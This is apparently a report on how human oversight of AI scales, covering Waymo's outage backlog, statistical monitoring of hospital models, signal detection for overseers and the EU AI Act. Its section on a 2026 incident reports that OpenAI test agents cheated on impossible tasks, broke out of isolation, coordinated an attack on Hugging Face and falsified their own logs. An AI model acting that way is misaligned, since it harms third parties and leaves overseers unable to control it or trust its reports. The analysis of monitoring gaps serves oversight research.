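On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. A spike in requests created a backlog, and the delayed answers added to the congestion.

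During a December power outage in San Francisco, Waymo's robotaxis stopped for at least two minutes nearly 1,600 times, according to Waymo data cited by city officials (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). The SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, refers to over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this is probably a count of stops, since one car can stop several times. In at least 63 cases, somebody had to retrieve a car by hand. The cars also delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters responding to two fires.

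The people who answered Waymo's emergency phone line were overloaded too. City dispatchers called it 31 times, and emergency staff once spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

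An average ratio of cars to assistants is a poor guide to such a surge. Suppose each of 3,000 cars sends one question an hour, at unrelated times. About 50 questions arrive in a typical minute, and 100 almost never do. But a power cut makes hundreds of cars send questions about the same thing at once. A company could employ enough assistants for the worst hour of the year, but most of them would have nothing to do the rest of the time.

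Waymo instead reduced the number of questions its cars ask. It can now tell the whole fleet about a regional outage, so the cars don't need to ask about dark traffic lights. This is sensible because the answer is nearly always the same, though it removes a human check in unusual conditions. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its service was new, and they had worked in smaller outages, but a check that makes a small fleet safer can become a hazard as the fleet grows.

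Handling each car's request separately may not be enough either, because an assistant who sees only one car can't plan the order in which to move several. Some robotaxis blocked one another during the power cut, and Stanford CIS, a research centre on technology and law, pointed out that clearing such a jam could require moving certain cars before others.

### False alarms from hundreds of models

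A hospital's AI tools usually keep running even when they get worse, so the safety officer depends on statistical alarms. *Scaling AI Monitoring in Clinical Care* (Murray, Sendak and colleagues) notes that health systems have no standard approach to overseeing AI at scale, so most have to develop their own.

Suppose a large hospital group runs 300 models and tests five properties of each one every week, with a 1% chance of a false alarm per test. If nothing has changed, it can expect

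300 × 5 × 0.01 = 15 false alarms a week.

Investigating 15 false alarms at two hours each takes 30 hours. If ten properties really have declined and the tests detect eight of them, the officer gets about 23 alarms, about two-thirds of them false. Sequential tests can limit the false alarms for one model over its lifetime, but the hospital still has to account for running so many tests.

As with the weekly tests of a single tool, the hospital could divide the 1% among all 1,500 tests, but it would then miss many real declines.

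False-discovery control is a compromise that limits the share of alarms that are false. The standard method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, uses each test's p-value, which is the probability of a result at least that extreme if nothing had changed. The hospital sorts its m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which

k-th smallest p-value ≤ k × q/m,

where q is the average share of false alarms it will accept. It then raises alarms for the k smallest p-values.

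Suppose the hospital runs 1,500 tests and accepts a false discovery rate of 10%. The limit for the eighth-smallest p-value is 8 × 0.1/1,500 ≈ 0.0005. If that p-value is 0.0004, and every larger one is above its own limit, the officer gets eight alarms. On average, no more than one alarm in ten will be false.

This guarantee holds when the tests are independent or related in certain ways. The tests for one model use the same patients, so the officer can't assume that it holds. A version based on the betting process described earlier works however the tests are related. The hospital raises k alarms if k of the sceptics each hold at least m/(k × q) units of money. For eight alarms, that is 1,875 units each, compared with 20 units for a single test. Detecting a rise in a tool's error rate from 7% to 15% would then take roughly 200 labelled scans instead of 80.

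Another problem is that the procedure counts every alarm equally. If a new scanner triggers 50 real but harmless alarms, the procedure will allow five or six false ones as well, and the officer may overlook the one alarm about missed haemorrhages. The hospital could reduce this problem by running the procedure separately for its most dangerous tools.

### Comparing systems with one another

When many copies of a system run in different places, an operator can look for the one that behaves differently. Ottun's doctoral thesis, *Practical Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence with Human Oversight* (2025), presents a method for this called AntiVenom, which uses each device's performance measurements to find irregularities and flag them for human review. The thesis applies it to poisoning attacks, in which someone tampers with the data a model learns from, and uses city-scale fleets of autonomous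 drones as an example.

A comparison suggested that AntiVenom could be faster than explanation methods, which were too slow for critical applications in the SPATIAL trials. But a change in a device's performance is only indirect evidence of a problem with its AI model. Another program could cause the same change, and a model could become less accurate without increasing the load on the device.

Comparing systems within a fleet also only works if most of them are healthy. Suppose 200 drones fly similar routes and one suddenly needs much more processing time. The operator can pick out that drone for inspection without any labels. But if an update harms all 200 in the same way, none of them stands out, so she would also have to compare the fleet with its own past.

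### Faults with a common cause

Simultaneous faults are especially likely when systems share a component. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* describes a malfunction in Wuhan, China, that stopped at least 100 robotaxis in the middle of the road. Many AI products can likewise depend on one base model, a general-purpose model that developers adapt for particular tasks.

Suppose 40 of the hospital group's tools use the same base model, and each has a serious fault about once every 40 months. If the faults are independent, the group deals with about one a month. If they all come from changes to the base model, all 40 tools fail on the same day about once every 40 months. The average number of faults is the same, but the second case would overwhelm a team that can easily handle the first.

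A hospital can prepare for this by keeping a list of which tools depend on which base model. Staff could then investigate 40 alarms from the same morning together, and try each new version of the base model on a few low-risk tools first. They would also need a way to keep working if all 40 tools were unavailable at once, which is harder than replacing one.

A shared cause can also make a decline easier to detect. Suppose a change to the base model raises every tool's error rate from 7% to 10%, and the hospital audits ten outputs per tool each week. Reliably detecting this increase takes about 1,350 audited outputs from before the change and as many from after it. Collecting the later outputs would take two and a half years for one tool, but less than a month for 40 tools together. Combining the results works best if the change affects all the tools similarly, since averaging could hide a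 serious decline in one of them.

Using different base models reduces the risk, though perhaps by less than a hospital would expect. Kim and colleagues found that even models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

### The Hugging Face incident

The methods so far account for causes that systems share, but otherwise mostly treat each system as separate. AI agents can also influence one another. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability worked together to break into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

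METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, investigated the agents' behaviour with help from a researcher at Redwood Research. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. Some were given tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they looked for ways to cheat. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack, which seemed aimed mainly at learning how the test was scored.

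The table sets the agents' activity beside what staff knew, based mainly on the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What staff saw and did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Exchanged notes through a shared software store and reached the internet | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | Probed OpenAI's internal network | Staff investigated the alert described earlier and let the test continue |
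| 4–5 July | Overloaded the software store until it failed | After another alert, responders found that agents had taken control of the store, and took it offline |
| 7 July | Began a new round of tests | OpenAI had added restrictions and allowed hacking tests to resume |
| 8–13 July | Built a new message board and, from 11 July, attacked Hugging Face | OpenAI had not yet detected the attack |
| 16–17 July | – | Hugging Face announced a breach. OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether its own data were affected |
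| 19–20 July | Broke further into OpenAI's systems | An alert led staff to stop the test. They then linked the agents to the breach and told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | – | OpenAI announced the incident publicly |

OpenAI therefore recognised its agents' role about nine days after the attack began and nearly eight weeks after its staff first saw the message board.

Nobody could have followed all the activity by reading it. The agents sent about ten messages a minute, and reading 70,000 at ten seconds each would take one person nearly five working weeks. But the volume doesn't explain the missed warnings. Responders knew about the board on 27 June, yet in early July the leaders in charge of incident response were still not aware of it or its significance. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response. Connecting the alerts would probably have helped more than hiring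 more people to read messages.

Random checks might have helped too. If OpenAI had launched 20,000 agents, the 1,200 on the board would be 6% of them, and a sample of 50 agents would include at least one with a probability of

1 − 0.94^50 ≈ 95%.

With 50,000 agents, the probability would still be about 70%. But in the first few hours, when only about 50 agents had joined, a sample of 50 from 20,000 would have included at least one of them only 12% of the time. The reviewer would also have to recognise the problem in an extremely long record.

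OpenAI says the safeguards in its products would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe, but the agents in these tests ran without those safeguards. OpenAI made this judgement after the event, so it is weaker evidence than an alarm during the attack would have been.

Even the investigation relied heavily on AI. Three people spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts to examine, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had successfully falsified part of the record of what they did. METR saw only small-scale falsification, but overseers still can't assume an agent's log is accurate, especially if the agent can alter it.

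### What is still unknown about interacting agents

Fan-out has no established equivalent for agents that communicate. A group of 1,200 agents has 719,400 possible pairs, so checking every relationship is much harder than checking every agent. An overseer would have to look for patterns in the whole group, such as a sudden rise in messages, but it isn't clear which patterns distinguish a harmful group from a useful one. OpenAI points out that communication between agents isn't inherently a problem and that many products rely on it, so a monitor that flagged every message would raise far too many false alarms.

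It is also unclear which agents an overseer should stop. METR estimates that one agent sent about 10% of the assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents METR picked at random, nine had received work that could be traced back to that agent. Stopping it early might have broken up the group, or another agent might have taken over its role. Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, so an overseer who judged each agent by its own results could misunderstand what it was doing.

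No one outside the AI companies knows how often this happens, either. METR focused on a single week and didn't examine OpenAI's response or the earlier incidents in training. Its data was also missing a small fraction of the relevant activity. The Decoder reports that, to find the causes, METR wants independent researchers to be able to run the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search training data for similar incidents.

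Keeping agents apart would make the usual staffing calculations more reliable, but it is also difficult. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI stopped giving new research agents the shared login that earlier agents had used for their message board. By the evening of 8 July, agents had built another board using only the access they needed to install software.

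## Can it be shown that an oversight arrangement works?

To show that an oversight arrangement works, an organisation has to compare the harm its AI system does under the arrangement with the harm the same system would do without it. Training records and hours of review can't replace that comparison.

Suppose the head-CT tool produces 1,000 outputs, 70 of them wrong, and the overseer objects to 80% of the wrong outputs and 10% of the good ones. She catches 56 of the 70 errors, but she also objects to 93 good outputs. If each objection just leads to a second reading, the arrangement has probably reduced harm. If her answer replaces the tool's, patients get 107 wrong results instead of 70, and the arrangement reduces harm only if missing one of the tool's errors does at least 1.7 times as much harm as replacing a correct result with a wrong one.

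### Why the comparison is rare

Few organisations ever see what would have happened without oversight. A hospital wouldn't let an AI tool diagnose half its patients alone to measure how much its radiologists contribute. Removing oversight may also be illegal where the law requires it.

Serious harm is usually rare, so a trial would have to be very large. If one patient in 1,000 comes to serious harm without oversight and one in 2,000 with it, a standard trial would need about 47,000 patients in each group to detect the difference reliably.

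Oversight can also change the system itself. The EDPS warns that organisations may test a system less thoroughly because they expect people to catch its mistakes. A fair comparison would then have to include the better system the organisation might have built or bought without overseers to rely on.

A hospital can get part of the answer with less effort by saving the tool's original output alongside the radiologist's final report, then checking both against the blind random audit described earlier. This shows how many errors the tool would have made alone and how many remained in the final reports. The hospital still has to estimate how much harm each kind of error does to patients. The method also works poorly for AI agents, because once an overseer stops an agent, nobody can be sure what it would have done next.

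Another option is to compare two arrangements that both seem safe enough to use. Departments could switch from one to the other in random order. This would show which arrangement is better, but both could still be worse than no oversight.

### Better judgement or more objections?

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, use signal detection theory to explain what affects how well people detect an AI system's errors. The theory assumes that each output gives the overseer some impression of how likely it is to be wrong. Wrong outputs tend to look more suspicious than good ones, but the two overlap. Her sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the average impressions that wrong and good outputs make on her, measured in units of their typical spread. Her criterion, c, is how suspicious an output must look before she objects:

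c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)].

Here z means the same as in the earlier formula for d′. A positive c means she is reluctant to object, and a negative c means she objects readily. The table compares three overseers who review the same 1,000 outputs.

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c | Errors caught (of 70) | Good outputs objected to (of 930) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 80% | 10% | 2.1 | 0.2 | 56 | 93 |
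| Beth | 90% | 20% | 2.1 | −0.2 | 63 | 186 |
| Clara | 90% | 10% | 2.6 | 0 | 63 | 93 |

Beth catches more errors than Anna because she objects more often, not because she is better at recognising them. A hospital could probably get Anna to perform like Beth by telling her to object whenever she is in doubt. To get her to perform like Clara, it would have to improve her judgement, for example with better training or a clearer display.

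Beth's extra objections may still be worthwhile. She catches seven more errors than Anna but makes 93 more mistaken objections, so her approach is better if a missed error does more than about 13 times as much harm as a mistaken objection. If only ten of the 1,000 outputs were wrong, a missed error would have to do more than about 99 times as much harm. People can't judge the arrangement if the employer reports only how many errors its overseers catch and not how many mistaken objections they make.

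The calculation assumes that the overseer's impressions of good and wrong outputs follow bell curves with the same spread, which may not be true. It also needs a reasonable number of cases, since an overseer who happened to raise no false alarms in a short test would have an infinite d′.

Unfairness is harder to fit into this framework, because someone has to choose a standard of fairness before anyone can count hits and false alarms. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) discusses a hiring tool whose provider promises that every group's selection rate will be at least 80% of the highest group's. Ten men and ten women apply, and the tool invites four of the men and three of the women. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the result is unfair by the provider's standard, and an overseer who approves it has missed an error. But inviting one more woman would have closed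 the gap, and EU courts have relied more on context than on fixed statistical limits to identify discrimination. The law could therefore permit a result that the overseer was wrong to approve under the provider's standard.

### Do overseers prevent discrimination?

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this in the experiment with about 1,400 professionals mentioned earlier. The EDPS calls it a field experiment, but it took place online. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants for jobs and loans. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes as a stand-in for job performance. They also played a game in which they received a loan, saw it triple and decided how much to pay back.

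The researchers used the results to train two kinds of AI model. The "generic" kind considered applicants' gender and nationality, and it strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans. The "fair" kind didn't have this information.

Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. 460 had no AI, 474 had a fair AI and 477 had a generic one. Those with an AI saw its overall grade for each applicant and how each characteristic had affected the grade. The researchers warned those with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. Participants' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

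Participants followed the fair AI no more than the generic one, and they didn't follow either very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI.

Participants without AI tended to favour women and Germans. Those with the fair AI also tended to favour Germans but showed no preference for women. Those with the generic AI discriminated against women and Italians. Participants' stated preferences influenced their choices about equally in all three groups.

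EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's own summary of the study, concludes that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The first part is well supported, since a warning and the power to choose differently didn't stop the generic AI's bias from affecting the results. But the experiment mainly compares people who had AI advice with people who had none. Testing whether oversight reduces harm would also require comparing the participants' choices with those the AI would have made alone. The generic AI strongly favoured men and participants followed it only loosely, so their choices were probably less biased against women than the AI's. If so, oversight reduced the discrimination without preventing it, though women would have done better still without the AI.

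The experiment also gave people little reason to be fair. Participants earned more by picking applicants who were good at arithmetic or repaid generously, and only a few euros were at stake. They made 12 choices and never learned how the applicants had performed, so the results can't show what an experienced overseer would do with months of feedback. In interviews afterwards with 13 of the professionals, participants asked for clearer advice on when to override an AI and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

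### What to measure

The working group on evaluation at the Dagstuhl seminar proposed measures for every part of an oversight arrangement. Langer and colleagues list them in the seminar report, and the table adds an example of each for head CT.

| What to assess | Proposed measures | Example for head CT |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Documentation, overall success, costs | Delayed treatments per 1,000 scans, and staff hours spent on oversight |
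| Overseers | Knowledge, motivation, efficiency, mental workload | A quiz on the kinds of bleed the tool often misses |
| AI system | Performance with and without oversight | Errors in the tool's saved outputs and in the final reports |
| Supporting software | How easy it is to interpret, and how well it detects problems | Share of wrong outputs that trigger a warning |
| Interventions | Time to resolution, agreement with protocols | Days between an alarm and a restriction on the tool |

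Comparing performance with and without oversight is the only measure that comes close to showing whether the arrangement works. The other measures mostly help to explain the result. If radiologists catch few errors and do poorly on a quiz, they may need more training. If they do well on the quiz but still catch few errors, the cause may be their workload or the display. But a good quiz result can't prove that they catch errors, and an organisation that can't measure performance directly may be tempted to treat it as proof.

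### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring, education and medicine. The European Commission has estimated that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk. The Act divides the work between providers, which develop the systems, and deployers, which use them.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The amount of oversight has to match the system's risks, autonomy and context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

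- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- stop it safely.

These abilities mostly concern causal power and epistemic access, two of the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for an effective overseer. For systems that identify people from their faces or other biometric data, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. National or EU law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

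Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Article 72 requires providers to have a plan for collecting and analysing data on how a system performs throughout its life after they sell it, and to use the data to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring continuous trustworthiness analysis.

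In July 2026, The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* that an amending law had postponed these duties for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The later date probably applies to the CT tool, because it is a medical device.

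Technical standards are supposed to turn these general duties into something a company can check. A company that follows an official "harmonised" standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. In 2025, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC were still working on a framework for trustworthy AI, and ISO/IEC 42105, an international standard relevant to oversight, was still a draft. That year, Laux and Ruschemeier noted that no harmonised standard yet explained how to make overseers aware of automation bias.

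### What public bodies do now

Public bodies already use people to check automated decisions, and the EDPS gives several examples in which this oversight was weaker than it appeared. In 2020, the UK's exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator used the algorithm. In Spain's Basque Country, police officers and judges use a tool that estimates the risk of severe violence by a partner. They often lacked the training to interpret its scores and sometimes followed them without question.

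VioGén, another Spanish system, assesses the risk of domestic violence. External auditors found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS treats this as a reason to ask whether the officers used their own judgement. As with any approval rate, the answer depends on how often the system is wrong.

The EDPS recommends regular external audits that examine how much overseers depend on the system, whether they see its answer before forming their own, and whether the organisation accepts disagreement. If there are too many decisions to check individually, overseers can review a sample that includes more of the risky or uncertain cases. But sampling usually finds a mistake only after the decision has taken effect, and people whose cases nobody samples may never learn that they were treated wrongly.

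The EDPS also suggests having two people review critical decisions, one after the other or independently. Signal detection theory shows how this could help. Suppose two reviewers each have Anna's 80% hit rate and 10% false-alarm rate, their mistakes are independent, and either can object. Together they catch 96% of errors and object to 19% of good outputs. This raises d′ from 2.1 to 2.6, which means their judgement is better and they aren't just readier to object. However, two people with the same training will miss some of the same errors. The gain could also disappear if the second reviewer sees the first one's decision and simply agrees.

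These recommendations are sensible, but the EDPS doesn't report how much harm any public body prevented by following them. Its examples of failure are better evidence that a formal right to intervene isn't enough.

### Why compliance is hard to test

An inspector could use a checklist to test whether a company meets its oversight duties. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) gives examples of items, such as whether anyone has told the overseer about automation bias and whether the system has a stop button. Checklists are cheap and familiar, but a company can tick every box even if its overseers catch no errors. A longer list wouldn't solve this, because there is no limit to the details it could include, from the skills an overseer needs to the maximum length of a shift.

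The alternative is to test overseers at work. Researchers could have them monitor a system for a set time and count how often they notice errors and respond correctly. This gives direct evidence, but it takes time and experts in experimental methods, so small businesses may be unable to afford it. The results also may not apply to a different workplace. Nobody has settled how often to repeat such a test, or whether a software update or a change of staff should trigger a new one.

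Langer and colleagues suggest combining the checklist with experiments, for example by running an experiment when the checklist doesn't give a clear result. This would save money, but it could miss the most worrying arrangements, which pass the checklist easily and still don't work. It would be safer to decide which arrangements need an experiment based on how much harm the AI system could do, regardless of the checklist result.

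They also point out that without specific standards, a company could describe almost any arrangement as compliant, especially if it can invent the justification afterwards. Before measuring its overseers' performance, a company could write down what they should achieve, so that it isn't suspected of doing this.

Article 14 requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a warning in the manual is not enough to meet this duty, because the article requires oversight to be effective. They also object to how the Act places the duty on providers. Providers control the system's design and instructions, but deployers control workload, training and working conditions, which can also cause automation bias. They think deployers should share the duty as far as they control the causes.

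Even then, a regulator would struggle to prove that automation bias affected a particular decision. An overseer who approves one wrong output may have been biased, tired or simply mistaken. Looking at more cases gives stronger evidence. If careful overseers miss 20% of errors, the chance that one of them would miss at least seven out of ten is less than 0.1%, assuming the cases are typical and the mistakes are independent. Missing that many would be strong evidence of poor oversight, but it wouldn't show that the AI's advice was the cause. To establish that, someone would have to test how the overseer judges similar cases without the advice.

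Laux and Ruschemeier expect such experiments to be too slow and expensive for most legal disputes, and they doubt that a standard psychological test will soon replace them. They think courts will have to rely mainly on experts, who could examine what the company told its overseers and use time stamps to look for decisions made too quickly. Approving a head scan in three seconds, for example, would be hard to defend. A long review is less informative, since the overseer may have left the scan open while doing something else.

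One proposal is for harmonised standards to refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, so that companies have to keep up with new findings. This is better than writing today's incomplete knowledge into a standard, though a small company would need someone to translate the research into practical advice. Standards should also cover the mistake of rejecting good AI advice, as well as that of following bad advice. The Joint Research Centre experiment supports this, because its participants ignored the fair AI about as often as the generic one.

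A provider can also avoid the oversight duties if it judges that its system poses no significant risk and meets one of the Act's exceptions. One exception covers systems that aren't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that automation bias could give such a system more influence than its provider intended, and no authority reviews the provider's judgement before the system goes on sale.

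### What a regulator could reasonably demand

A regulator can ask whether the arrangement catches errors without unacceptable drawbacks, instead of having to prove what an overseer was thinking. This is closer to the Act's purpose and much easier to measure. The amount of evidence required should depend on how much harm the system could do.

The regulator could require deployers to write a short plan before using any high-risk system. In the plan, the deployer would name the harms overseers are meant to prevent, the people who can stop the system, and the hit rate and false-alarm rate it considers acceptable. The deployer would also estimate how much worse a missed error is than a mistaken objection. People may reasonably disagree about that estimate, so the deployer should show whether the arrangement still looks worthwhile if the estimate is higher or lower.

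The deployer should also keep the system's original outputs, the overseers' decisions and the time of each. These records take little effort to keep if the software saves them automatically, and without them nobody can later reconstruct what the system would have done alone.

For systems that could cause serious harm, the regulator should also require a blind audit. Suppose ten hospitals use the same CT tool and each has an expert read 200 random scans. At five minutes per scan, each hospital would need about 17 hours. If 7% of the tool's outputs are wrong, the 2,000 scans will include about 140 errors. If radiologists caught 80% of those errors, the margin of error would be about 7 percentage points, which is enough to show that radiologists at these hospitals catch at least 70% of errors overall. A single hospital's sample would include only about 14 errors, too few to show this.

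The provider is a sensible choice to organise this audit, since it already has to collect performance data under Article 72 and can spread the cost among its customers. But it has an interest in a good result, so somebody independent should choose the scans and check the analysis. Each hospital would still need to check for local problems, because a good average could hide one department where radiologists approve everything.

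Random audits are less useful when errors are very rare. If one output in 1,000 is wrong, 2,000 audited outputs will contain only about two errors. In that case, the regulator could accept results from seeded errors, provided someone independent wrote them and the deployer also reported its false-alarm rate on ordinary outputs.

The deployer should repeat the measurements after major updates or changes in staffing, and at least once a year for the most dangerous systems. If the overseers don't reach the level set in the plan, the regulator should give the deployer a fixed time to improve the arrangement and restrict the system's use in the meantime. A deployer that says it can't measure its overseers' performance at all should have to show that the system is safe enough without them.
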